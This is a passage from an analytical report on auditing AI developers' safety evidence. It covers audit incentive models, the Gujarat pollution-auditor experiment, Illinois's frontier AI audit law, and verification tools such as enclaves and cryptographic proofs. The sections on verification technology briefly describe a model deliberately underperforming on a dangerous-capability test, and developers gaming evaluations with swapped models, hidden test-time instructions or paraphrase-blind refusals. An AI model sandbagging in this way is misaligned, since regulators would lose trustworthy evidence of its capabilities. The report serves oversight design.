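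This weakness is more serious in the audit game, where a developer can't see in advance how carefully its auditor will check. Suppose the regulator pays an auditor 30 and takes the money back if a fabrication the auditor missed comes to light. If every missed fabrication comes to light, careful work protects the 30 in the same cases where it would have earned a reward of 30, so the fabricated share is again 16.7 per cent. If only half of missed fabrications come to light, the auditor works carefully only when the share reaches 33 per cent, and at that level the regulator would rather refuse every file.

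The scheme therefore works best when developers can tell how good the auditor is, for example because they know its equipment and staff. It also requires a government that can find what the auditor misses. Bova et al. accept this and describe private auditing as a complement to government monitoring.

Bova et al. also compare their auditors with a government regulator that always invests. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low enough that society would prefer speed. Private auditors mostly stop investing in those cases because they can't change what companies do and would lose their payments. Whether private auditing is preferable depends on how likely the risks are to be low. Bova et al. find that slowing companies unnecessarily becomes a minor concern if an accident would cause large losses to outsiders.

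### Who checks the auditors

Repeating some of an auditor's work can reveal a skipped audit even when the developer was honest. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in five and can always tell when the first auditor did no work. An auditor with more than 15 to lose will then do the work, even if nobody fabricates, because skipping it saves 3 but loses more than 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average. If the regulator audits a fifth of all files, the repeats cost it only 0.12 per file.

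The regulator then has to either fix the rate of these checks in advance or decide case by case whether to check. The United States has tried something like both. Before 2002, oversight of the accounting firms that audited public companies relied heavily on peer review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an independent body that inspects those firms.

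Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, model extreme versions of the two systems. An investment project is good or bad with equal probability, and the company always says it is good. The harder an auditor works, the more likely it is to spot a bad project. If it misses one, a reviewer acting for investors may still catch it, and the auditor then pays a penalty. A peer reviewer has inside knowledge and decides how closely to check after seeing the auditor's opinion. A public inspector lacks this knowledge but commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts work.

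We solved the model's equations for one invented case to show the size of the effects. The loss from a bad project is half the cost parameter for checking (*I*/*c* = 0.5), and the auditor's penalty is 0.8 times the cost parameter for its effort (*L*/*k* = 0.8).

| How the reviewer decides | Chance that it uncovers a failed audit | Chance that the auditor spots a bad project | Bad projects that nobody spots, per 100 projects |
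|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards, with no inside knowledge | 24% | 10% | 35 |
| In advance | 32% | 13% | 30 |
| Afterwards, with perfect knowledge | 50% | 20% | 20 |

If the reviewer is uninformed, committing to checks in advance works better than leaving them to its discretion, because the auditor works harder when it can count on more checking. A well-informed reviewer's discretion works better still, since the reviewer saves its effort for the audits that failed, and auditors know this. Gao and colleagues prove that discretion is preferable whenever the reviewer's knowledge is good enough. In our case, that means knowing the truth about only 6 or 7 projects in every 100.

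Commitment was far more valuable in the audit game, where it raised the regulator's payoff from 3.33 to 9.4 per file. It matters less here because the auditors in this model always miss some bad projects, so a reviewer with discretion always has some reason to check. A regulator loses that reason when it believes every file is genuine.

Gao and colleagues also find that more expensive checks favour commitment, because they make a reviewer with discretion reluctant to follow up its suspicions. Heavier penalties for auditors also favour commitment. A reviewer with discretion expects better work from auditors who face a heavy penalty, so it checks them less, whereas a reviewer that can commit checks them more to take advantage of their greater fear. The model leaves out the favours that firms may do each other when they take turns as reviewer, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a subject for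 later work. Such favours are probably the most serious objection to peer review in a small industry.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on paying and checking auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator on *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The study ran alongside the inspection experiment described earlier. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

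The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors often can't have taken all the required measurements.

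The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
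4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it.

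| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The auditors' invented readings were also wrong at some of the cleanest plants, where back-checks found levels far below the limit. An auditor who always reports a figure just under the limit misreports clean plants as well as dirty ones, so a back-check at either kind of plant can catch the false reading.

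Under the old system, about 44 per cent of back-check readings broke the limit and auditors concealed about two thirds of those violations, which implies a detection rate of roughly 0.35. Under the reformed system, the rate was about 0.86. In our example, that increase would turn audits that aren't worth having into very good ones, although a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a safety evaluation.

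The reform changed how the same audit firms behaved. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Reformed plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audit visits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

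The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. More honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on the results.

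The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every reformed plant got all of them. Auditors reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher at these plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor that receives a higher fee without any checks can keep the money, while one that faces checks but still needs plants to hire it can profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

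Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years and that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The same concern applies to any system for checking auditors, because the checkers also need to be checked.

### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies building the most advanced AI models. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York required such audits at the time (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

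The Illinois law requires an audit of each company every year, so the audits don't depend on whether officials expect to find anything. This solves the commitment problem, which remains under the European Union's AI Act because the Act lets the Commission evaluate models but doesn't require it to. When every company is audited, a detection rate of 0.12 is enough to deter fabrication in our example. The concern in Illinois is how hard the auditors will look.

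| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| What the fee depends on | Whatever the two agree | Accuracy, from the second year | It may not depend on the result |
| Safeguards on the auditor | Certificates, limits on repeat work | Repeats of 20% of readings | Rules on competence and conflicts of interest |

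Illinois still lets developers hire their own auditors, but with several safeguards. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit, and that payment can't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law. Skadden adds that auditors need technical expertise and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

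These rules are useful, but Gujarat also had rules on competence and repeat engagements, and its auditors still invented readings. The auditors in the Delve affair were also supposed to be independent. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings still hopes for next year's contract, which the developer controls. Unlike the back-checks, none of the Illinois safeguards listed here repeats any of the auditor's work.

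Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, says it covers compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says it covers the Act's requirements generally, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says it examines model risks and mitigations. If DLA Piper's narrower description is right, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit by following that framework.

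*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a similar problem. An AI vendor has to be transparent enough for customers to buy its system, and it can separately spend money on making the system less harmful. The vendor is only as transparent as customers require, and it reduces harm only as far as the threat of enforcement makes this worthwhile. In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, 37 per cent when customers are locked in and nobody audits independently, and zero when strong independent audits are combined with easier switching between vendors. The zero depends on the assumed strength of auditing, but the example shows why an audit needs to examine more than the documents that customers can see.

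Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is more optimistic, describing the law as part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. Auditors with access to internal records could certainly catch a developer that had ignored its own framework, but it is less certain how serious the consequences would be for the developer. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, which reported on the bill as it went to the governor.

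In our example, if a single fine of that size were the only consequence, an audit with a detection rate of 0.6 would cost a fabricator 1.8 on average, while fabrication would save it 18 compared with genuine evaluation. Bad publicity could cost a developer much more. Crowell & Moring note that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days, so customers and investors will learn something about the result. But this pressure also depends on the auditor reporting what it found.

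Audits may be better in Illinois than in Gujarat because the developers are few and closely watched, and an audit firm with a valuable reputation might not risk it for one client. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have stronger incentives to protect their reputations in concentrated markets. They add that, judging from recent American history, this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

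The state could borrow parts of the Gujarat reform. Large developers will already pay fees towards the cost of administering the law, and the state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way. It could also assign auditors for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for industries where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Random assignment would be difficult if only a handful of firms were qualified. Back-checks might be an easier first step, because the second team would repeat only a fraction of each audit.

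## How verification technology changes the game

A back-check needs a second team of people, and qualified people may be scarce. Machines can do some of the same work. They can secure a record so that nobody can change it unnoticed, run a test where the developer can't interfere, or repeat a sample of the results. How each of these tools affects fabrication depends on which parameter of the audit game it changes.

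### Which number a tool changes

Each row of the table changes one number in the example, for a regulator that can't commit to an audit rate.

| Change | Tools that could bring it about | Audit rate *q*\* | Fabricated share *x*\* | Regulator's payoff per file | Honest developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.20 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 30 |
| Fabrication costs 11 instead of 2 | Dated records signed by an outside laboratory | 0.10 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 30 |
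| Fabrication costs just over 20 | Test results that are very hard to forge | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Genuine evaluation costs 11 instead of 20 | Automated tests that shorten the delay | 0.10 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 39 |
| An audit costs 1 instead of 3 | Logs that link each claim to its raw record | 0.20 | 5.6% | 7.8 | 30 |
| Detection rate is 0.9 instead of 0.6 | Re-running a sample of the tests | 0.13 | 11.1% | 5.6 | 30 |

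Making forgery harder halves the audit rate but, as before, doesn't change the fabricated share until forgery costs as much as testing. When forgery costs 19, the regulator audits about one file in 90, and a sixth of the files are still fabricated. Once forgery costs more than 20, honest testing is cheaper, so the regulator has no reason to suspect a file and trust can't collapse.

The exception is concealers, the only developers who still fabricate evidence when forgery costs between 20 and 50. If they submit 5 of every 100 files, a regulator that cannot commit to an audit policy approves every file without auditing and gets 8 per file. Forgers can also share the cost of breaking a verification tool. If a break costs 500 and works for 20 products, each forger pays 25, which is more than forgery is worth to an ordinary developer but less than it is worth to a concealer.

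Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attestable Audits* that their method could move the cost of running benchmark tests from regulators to developers. Suppose this cut the cost of an audit from 3 to 1 and added 2 to the cost of genuine evaluation. The audit rate would rise to 22 per cent because developers would save more by fabricating evidence, but the fabricated share would still fall to 5.6 per cent. The regulator would gain 4.4 per file and each honest developer would lose 2.

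### Hashes, timestamps and signed logs

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a developer gives the regulator the hash of its test records in March, the regulator can recompute it from the records in September and see whether anyone has edited them since. The developer can keep the records confidential in the meantime. A timestamp from an independent service shows that the records already existed on a certain date.

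A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key. In a simple signed log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The regulator must still trust the people who hold the keys. It also needs its own copy of the latest hash, because a developer with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain.

A developer can hash and sign an invented test result just as it can a real one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, expects more from hashes and signatures, and proposes that developers put their test findings, logs and legal declarations into a hashed and dated bundle, and that a certifier issue a signed licence that refers to it. Saparning says that checking the bundle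 before scoring prevents "paper compliance". But the check covers only whether the required documents are present, correctly hashed and consistent with each other, so a careful fabricator can pass it.

Hashes are more useful if the regulator demands them early. Suppose a fabricator could invent raw records in the weeks between the notice of an audit and the auditor's visit, and that this would cut the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the lowest rate at which audits are worthwhile. If developers must submit hashes of their raw records with the file, a fabricator can't add convincing records later.

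A log can also expose selective reporting. If a developer must register its ten tests before starting them and then submits only eight results, an auditor can see that two are missing. The developer could still try the tests privately first and register only those it expects to pass. Requiring dated entries throughout a six-month evaluation has the same effect as the compulsory waiting period, although a fabricator could write all the entries on the first day and release them on schedule.

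Good records also reduce the work of an audit. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the argument that a product or decision meets the rules. A separate program rejects any claim that doesn't cite an approved source, unless it is labeled as an assumption for a person to review. A ledger records which model drafted each claim, which documents it used and who edited the result. An auditor could follow these links instead of searching through files, though the paper gives worked examples and doesn't measure the time saved.

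### Tests inside secure hardware

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. Schnabl and colleagues use this to test an AI model when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
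2. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation covering both. The developer and auditor check that this is the software they expected.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with an attestation that contains the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
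5. A public log stores the attestation. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, a further attestation shows that it is the model that took the test.

Without the last step, a developer could test a cautious model and sell a different one. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train the model on the answers.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave relative to a GPU. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, against the GPU's 202, so 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of 8 minutes.

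In our example, a test of ten million tokens would cost $580 at the enclave price, which is small next to the developer's stakes in the millions. But one enclave would take two months to run the test, so the tester would need many machines.

The enclave's limited memory is harder to work around. Fitting the model into the enclave meant storing its parameters less precisely, and this compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the version on the GPU. A regulator would have to decide whether a test of the compressed model counts as a test of the product. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times and to run the uncompressed model. When they wrote, however, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

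The regulator must also trust the company that makes the hardware, which in this trial was Amazon. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, including by tampering with how the machine addresses its memory. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make results harder to fake, because a forger would have to break all of it to produce matching results. But the developer's model would then be in several enclaves, and a thief could steal it by breaking any one of them.

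### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check the result of a calculation without seeing its private inputs or trusting the computer that ran it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model and writes the calculation as a set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The verifier checks the equations at random points.

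A few random checks are enough because a false equation fails at almost every point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if someone falsely claims that two lines are the same, checking one point picked at random from a billion will miss the lie at most one time in a billion. The proof systems use the same kind of check on more complicated curves.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public data. This is close to what a safety regulator needs, but such proofs long seemed too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and an extrapolation from that figure that proving a 2,000-token reply would take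 18 days.

The extrapolation assumes a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) instead proves a whole reply together, since a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in one run. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the paper's measurements, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At these rates, a test of 1,000 questions with 4,096 tokens each would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. Checking the proofs would take five hours on one processor core, and storing them would take about 140 gigabytes.

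Each of Sable's proofs reveals part of the committed weights, though, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. A developer that submitted nineteen tests of about 1,000 proofs each would therefore have given the regulator its model. For this reason, Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps a model's weights hidden. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens a second on one GPU for a model that uses 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters per token. By default, though, a proof confirms only the next token after a passage of text.

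Both systems replace the model's usual decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because computers round decimals in ways that vary from run to run. This changes the model. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions and scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a knowledge test. A safety result proved for the whole-number version is therefore evidence about the product only if the developer sells that version or can show that it behaves like the original.

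A verifier must also trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. Solberg checked the software by corrupting each message in a proof and confirming that the verifier rejected it. This is sensible, but it can't cover every possible attack. The published commitment must come from someone other than the developer, or from a calculation that anyone can repeat. The regulator also needs to see the full prompt, because a developer could add hidden safety instructions during the test and remove them for customers.

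Language models often choose words partly at random, so a developer that controlled the random numbers could also cheat by repeating the test until every answer looked safe. In Solberg's design, the person asking for the proof supplies a number that helps determine those random numbers. The developer could still refuse to finish runs it disliked, so Solberg suggests counting refusals to discourage this.

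### Re-running a random sample

A regulator with a copy of the model can repeat some of the tests itself, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If a developer invented a proportion *g* of its results and the regulator can recognise an invented result when it repeats the test, *n* repeats catch the developer with probability

1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A regulator that repeats ten tests has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching a developer who invented half of the results. If the developer invented only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and the regulator would need to repeat 45 tests to raise it to 90 per cent.

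An ordinary developer has little reason to invent only a twentieth of its test results, since skipping those tests saves only about a twentieth of the cost. A developer concealing two dangerous failures among 1,000 results has a strong reason to change just those two. Re-running ten tests at random would include at least one of them only 2 per cent of the time. Random re-running is therefore good at exposing a wholly invented file but poor at finding a few altered results. The regulator could also repeat the tests that matter most for safety.

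Rounding is a problem here as well. If the first run and the repeat round differently, one word of an answer may change, and then every word after it can change too. A regulator that required identical answers would fail honest developers, while one that allowed any difference would let invented answers pass. *DiFR* is part of the research on telling honest variation from substitution. Song points out that these methods work when the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers. Customers of a closed model have none of these. A regulator could demand them by law, but developers would have to trust it to keep them secret.

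Other methods sample the steps of the calculation rather than whole answers. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values in a run and reveals only a selected path through them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system that proved the whole calculation took 388 seconds. The sampled proof is larger (3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes) and reveals the weights along the path.

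Song's system samples the calculation without revealing the model's weights. It checks the model's ordinary arithmetic instead of a whole-number version, but its guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song set the default to catch providers who switch to a cheaper model, a substitution that changes the whole calculation. A safety regulator would need a stricter setting, because a developer could hide a dangerous answer by changing very little of the calculation.

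### Genuine records of poor tests

A regulator relying on a test result needs to know that nobody altered the record, that somebody ran the test on this model, and that the test was good. Hashes and signed logs make alterations detectable. Secure enclaves, cryptographic proofs and repeat runs help establish that somebody ran the test, and on which model. None of these methods establishes whether the test was good.

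The provenance of evidence, meaning where it came from, is distinct from its adequacy, meaning whether it supports the conclusion. Moghaddam concedes that linking a claim to its source guarantees neither correctness nor completeness. An enclave can provide excellent proof that a model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, but that score is almost no help in judging whether the model would help someone make a weapon. If a model deliberately does badly on a test for a dangerous skill, the enclave will correctly attest the misleading score.

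Companies can also improve a score without making the product safer. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study platforms that recommend content to children. The rules in their study treat measured exposure to harmful posts as evidence of compliance. A platform can often choose between versions of the same post with different wording, captions or thumbnails, and harm-detection software may score them differently.

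Suppose a fifth of the posts a platform recommends are harmful, and the detector gives each harmful post 0.9 and every other post 0. The platform's average score is 0.18. The platform then replaces the harmful posts with reworded versions that score 0.1. The average falls to 0.02, although children see as much harmful material as before. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the platform had calculated 0.02 correctly.

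Burnat and Davidson propose grouping versions with the same meaning and giving each the highest score in its group. In the example, the reworded posts go back to 0.9 and the average to 0.18, so the platform gains nothing by rewording. The rule also limits how much harmful material a platform can show at a given average score. In one of the paper's test cases, every group of harmful posts has a top score of at least 0.85, so a platform with an average of 0.20 can show at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, harmful material. If each version keeps its own score, the lowest score for a harmful post is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a limit of 200 per cent, which is too high to rule anything out.

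This repair depends on an agreed list of which versions mean the same thing. Burnat and Davidson don't model a platform that invents new versions or lobbies to change the list, and they tested the rule only on synthetic data. People also disagree about meaning, and a platform could concentrate on the few posts they dispute. The idea still suits safety tests of language models. A developer might train a model to refuse the exact wording of a dangerous question, while the model still answers a paraphrase. A regulator could ask each question in several ways and score the model on its worst answer.

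### How effort moves to the unverified part

A tool that protects only part of a safety file changes what developers fabricate. In the earlier file, the security test costs 13, staff training costs 7, and a developer can fake either for 1. If the security test runs in an enclave that nobody can break, the developer does the test but can still save 6 by faking the training. Checking the training in 6.7 per cent of files still deters developers from faking it.

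Without commitment, though, the tool may leave the regulator worse off. Suppose the regulator loses 15 on average, instead of 30, from a product with a real security test but fake training. An audit then prevents less harm, so audits aren't worthwhile until a third of the files are fabricated (3 / (0.6 × 15)). The regulator's payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.7 per file. Each fabrication does less harm, but the regulator tolerates twice as many, and each one replaces a genuine file worth 10.

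The regulator avoids this loss if the tool makes audits cheaper. An audit that only has to examine the training might cost 1.5 instead of 3, which would return the fabricated share to one sixth and raise the regulator's payoff to 5.8. If the regulator can commit to checking the training in slightly more than 6.7 per cent of files, its payoff is 9.8 even if each audit still costs 3.

A field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, shows how large the gap between verified and unverified claims can be. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax agency, but taxpayers must report other income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. The agency thoroughly audited a random half of the group and did not audit the other half.

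Evasion was well below 1 per cent for income reported by third parties, but roughly 40 per cent for self-reported income. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most income in Denmark. The following year, the tax agency sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning that it might audit them. The warnings and the earlier audits increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

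The experiment randomised the audits and the letters but not the reporting system, so part of the gap may reflect differences between employees and people who run businesses. It also doesn't show that verifying wages pushed evasion into other income. Auditors may have missed cash payments that left no trace, so the true gap may be even wider. But the response to the letters supports having regulators concentrate audits on claims that nobody else has verified.

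Employers are useful witnesses partly because they need their own wage records and usually gain little by understating wages. A safety regulator could look for similar witnesses, such as a data centre that bills the developer for computing time or a laboratory that keeps samples. Their records would be much weaker evidence if the developer owned the data centre or was the laboratory's only customer.

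### Whether a regulator that trusts the tool will stop auditing

A regulator has little reason to abandon a check that uses almost no resources. A computer can verify the attestation on every file as it arrives, so no official has to decide each time whether the check is worthwhile. Automatic verification therefore solves much of the commitment problem for the part of the file it covers.

Officials can more easily abandon the audits that still need people. If they believe that the tool has ended fabrication, they will see no reason to pay 3 for an audit, and they will be right as long as the tool works. Moghaddam notes that researchers have studied public officials who rely too heavily on algorithmic recommendations, so officials may also trust the tool more than the evidence justifies.

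Suppose the officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that someone has broken the tool and that every file is now a fabrication. Auditing a file would prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × 30 = 1.8, which is less than the cost of the audit. They would approve every file without auditing until they thought that chance had reached one in six. Until then, if the tool were broken, they would lose 30 on each file without finding out.

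This calculation undervalues audits because it counts only the audited file. Exposing one forgery would also give the regulator reason to suspect the others. With 600 files a year, six random audits cost 18 in total. If every file were a forgery, those six audits would expose at least one 99.6 per cent of the time. If only a tenth were forgeries, six audits would expose at least one 31 per cent of the time, and 30 audits would do so 84 per cent of the time. Thirty audits cost 90 a year, or 0.15 per file.

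Such audits are far too rare to deter fabrication on their own, since that would take 120 audits a year without the tool. Their purpose is to detect forgeries that the tool has accepted. A binding rule must require them, because each one will usually find nothing and so will be tempting to skip. Like any second auditor, these auditors must look at different evidence, for instance by interviewing the testers or repeating the test on another machine, because verifying a forged attestation again would only repeat the original error.
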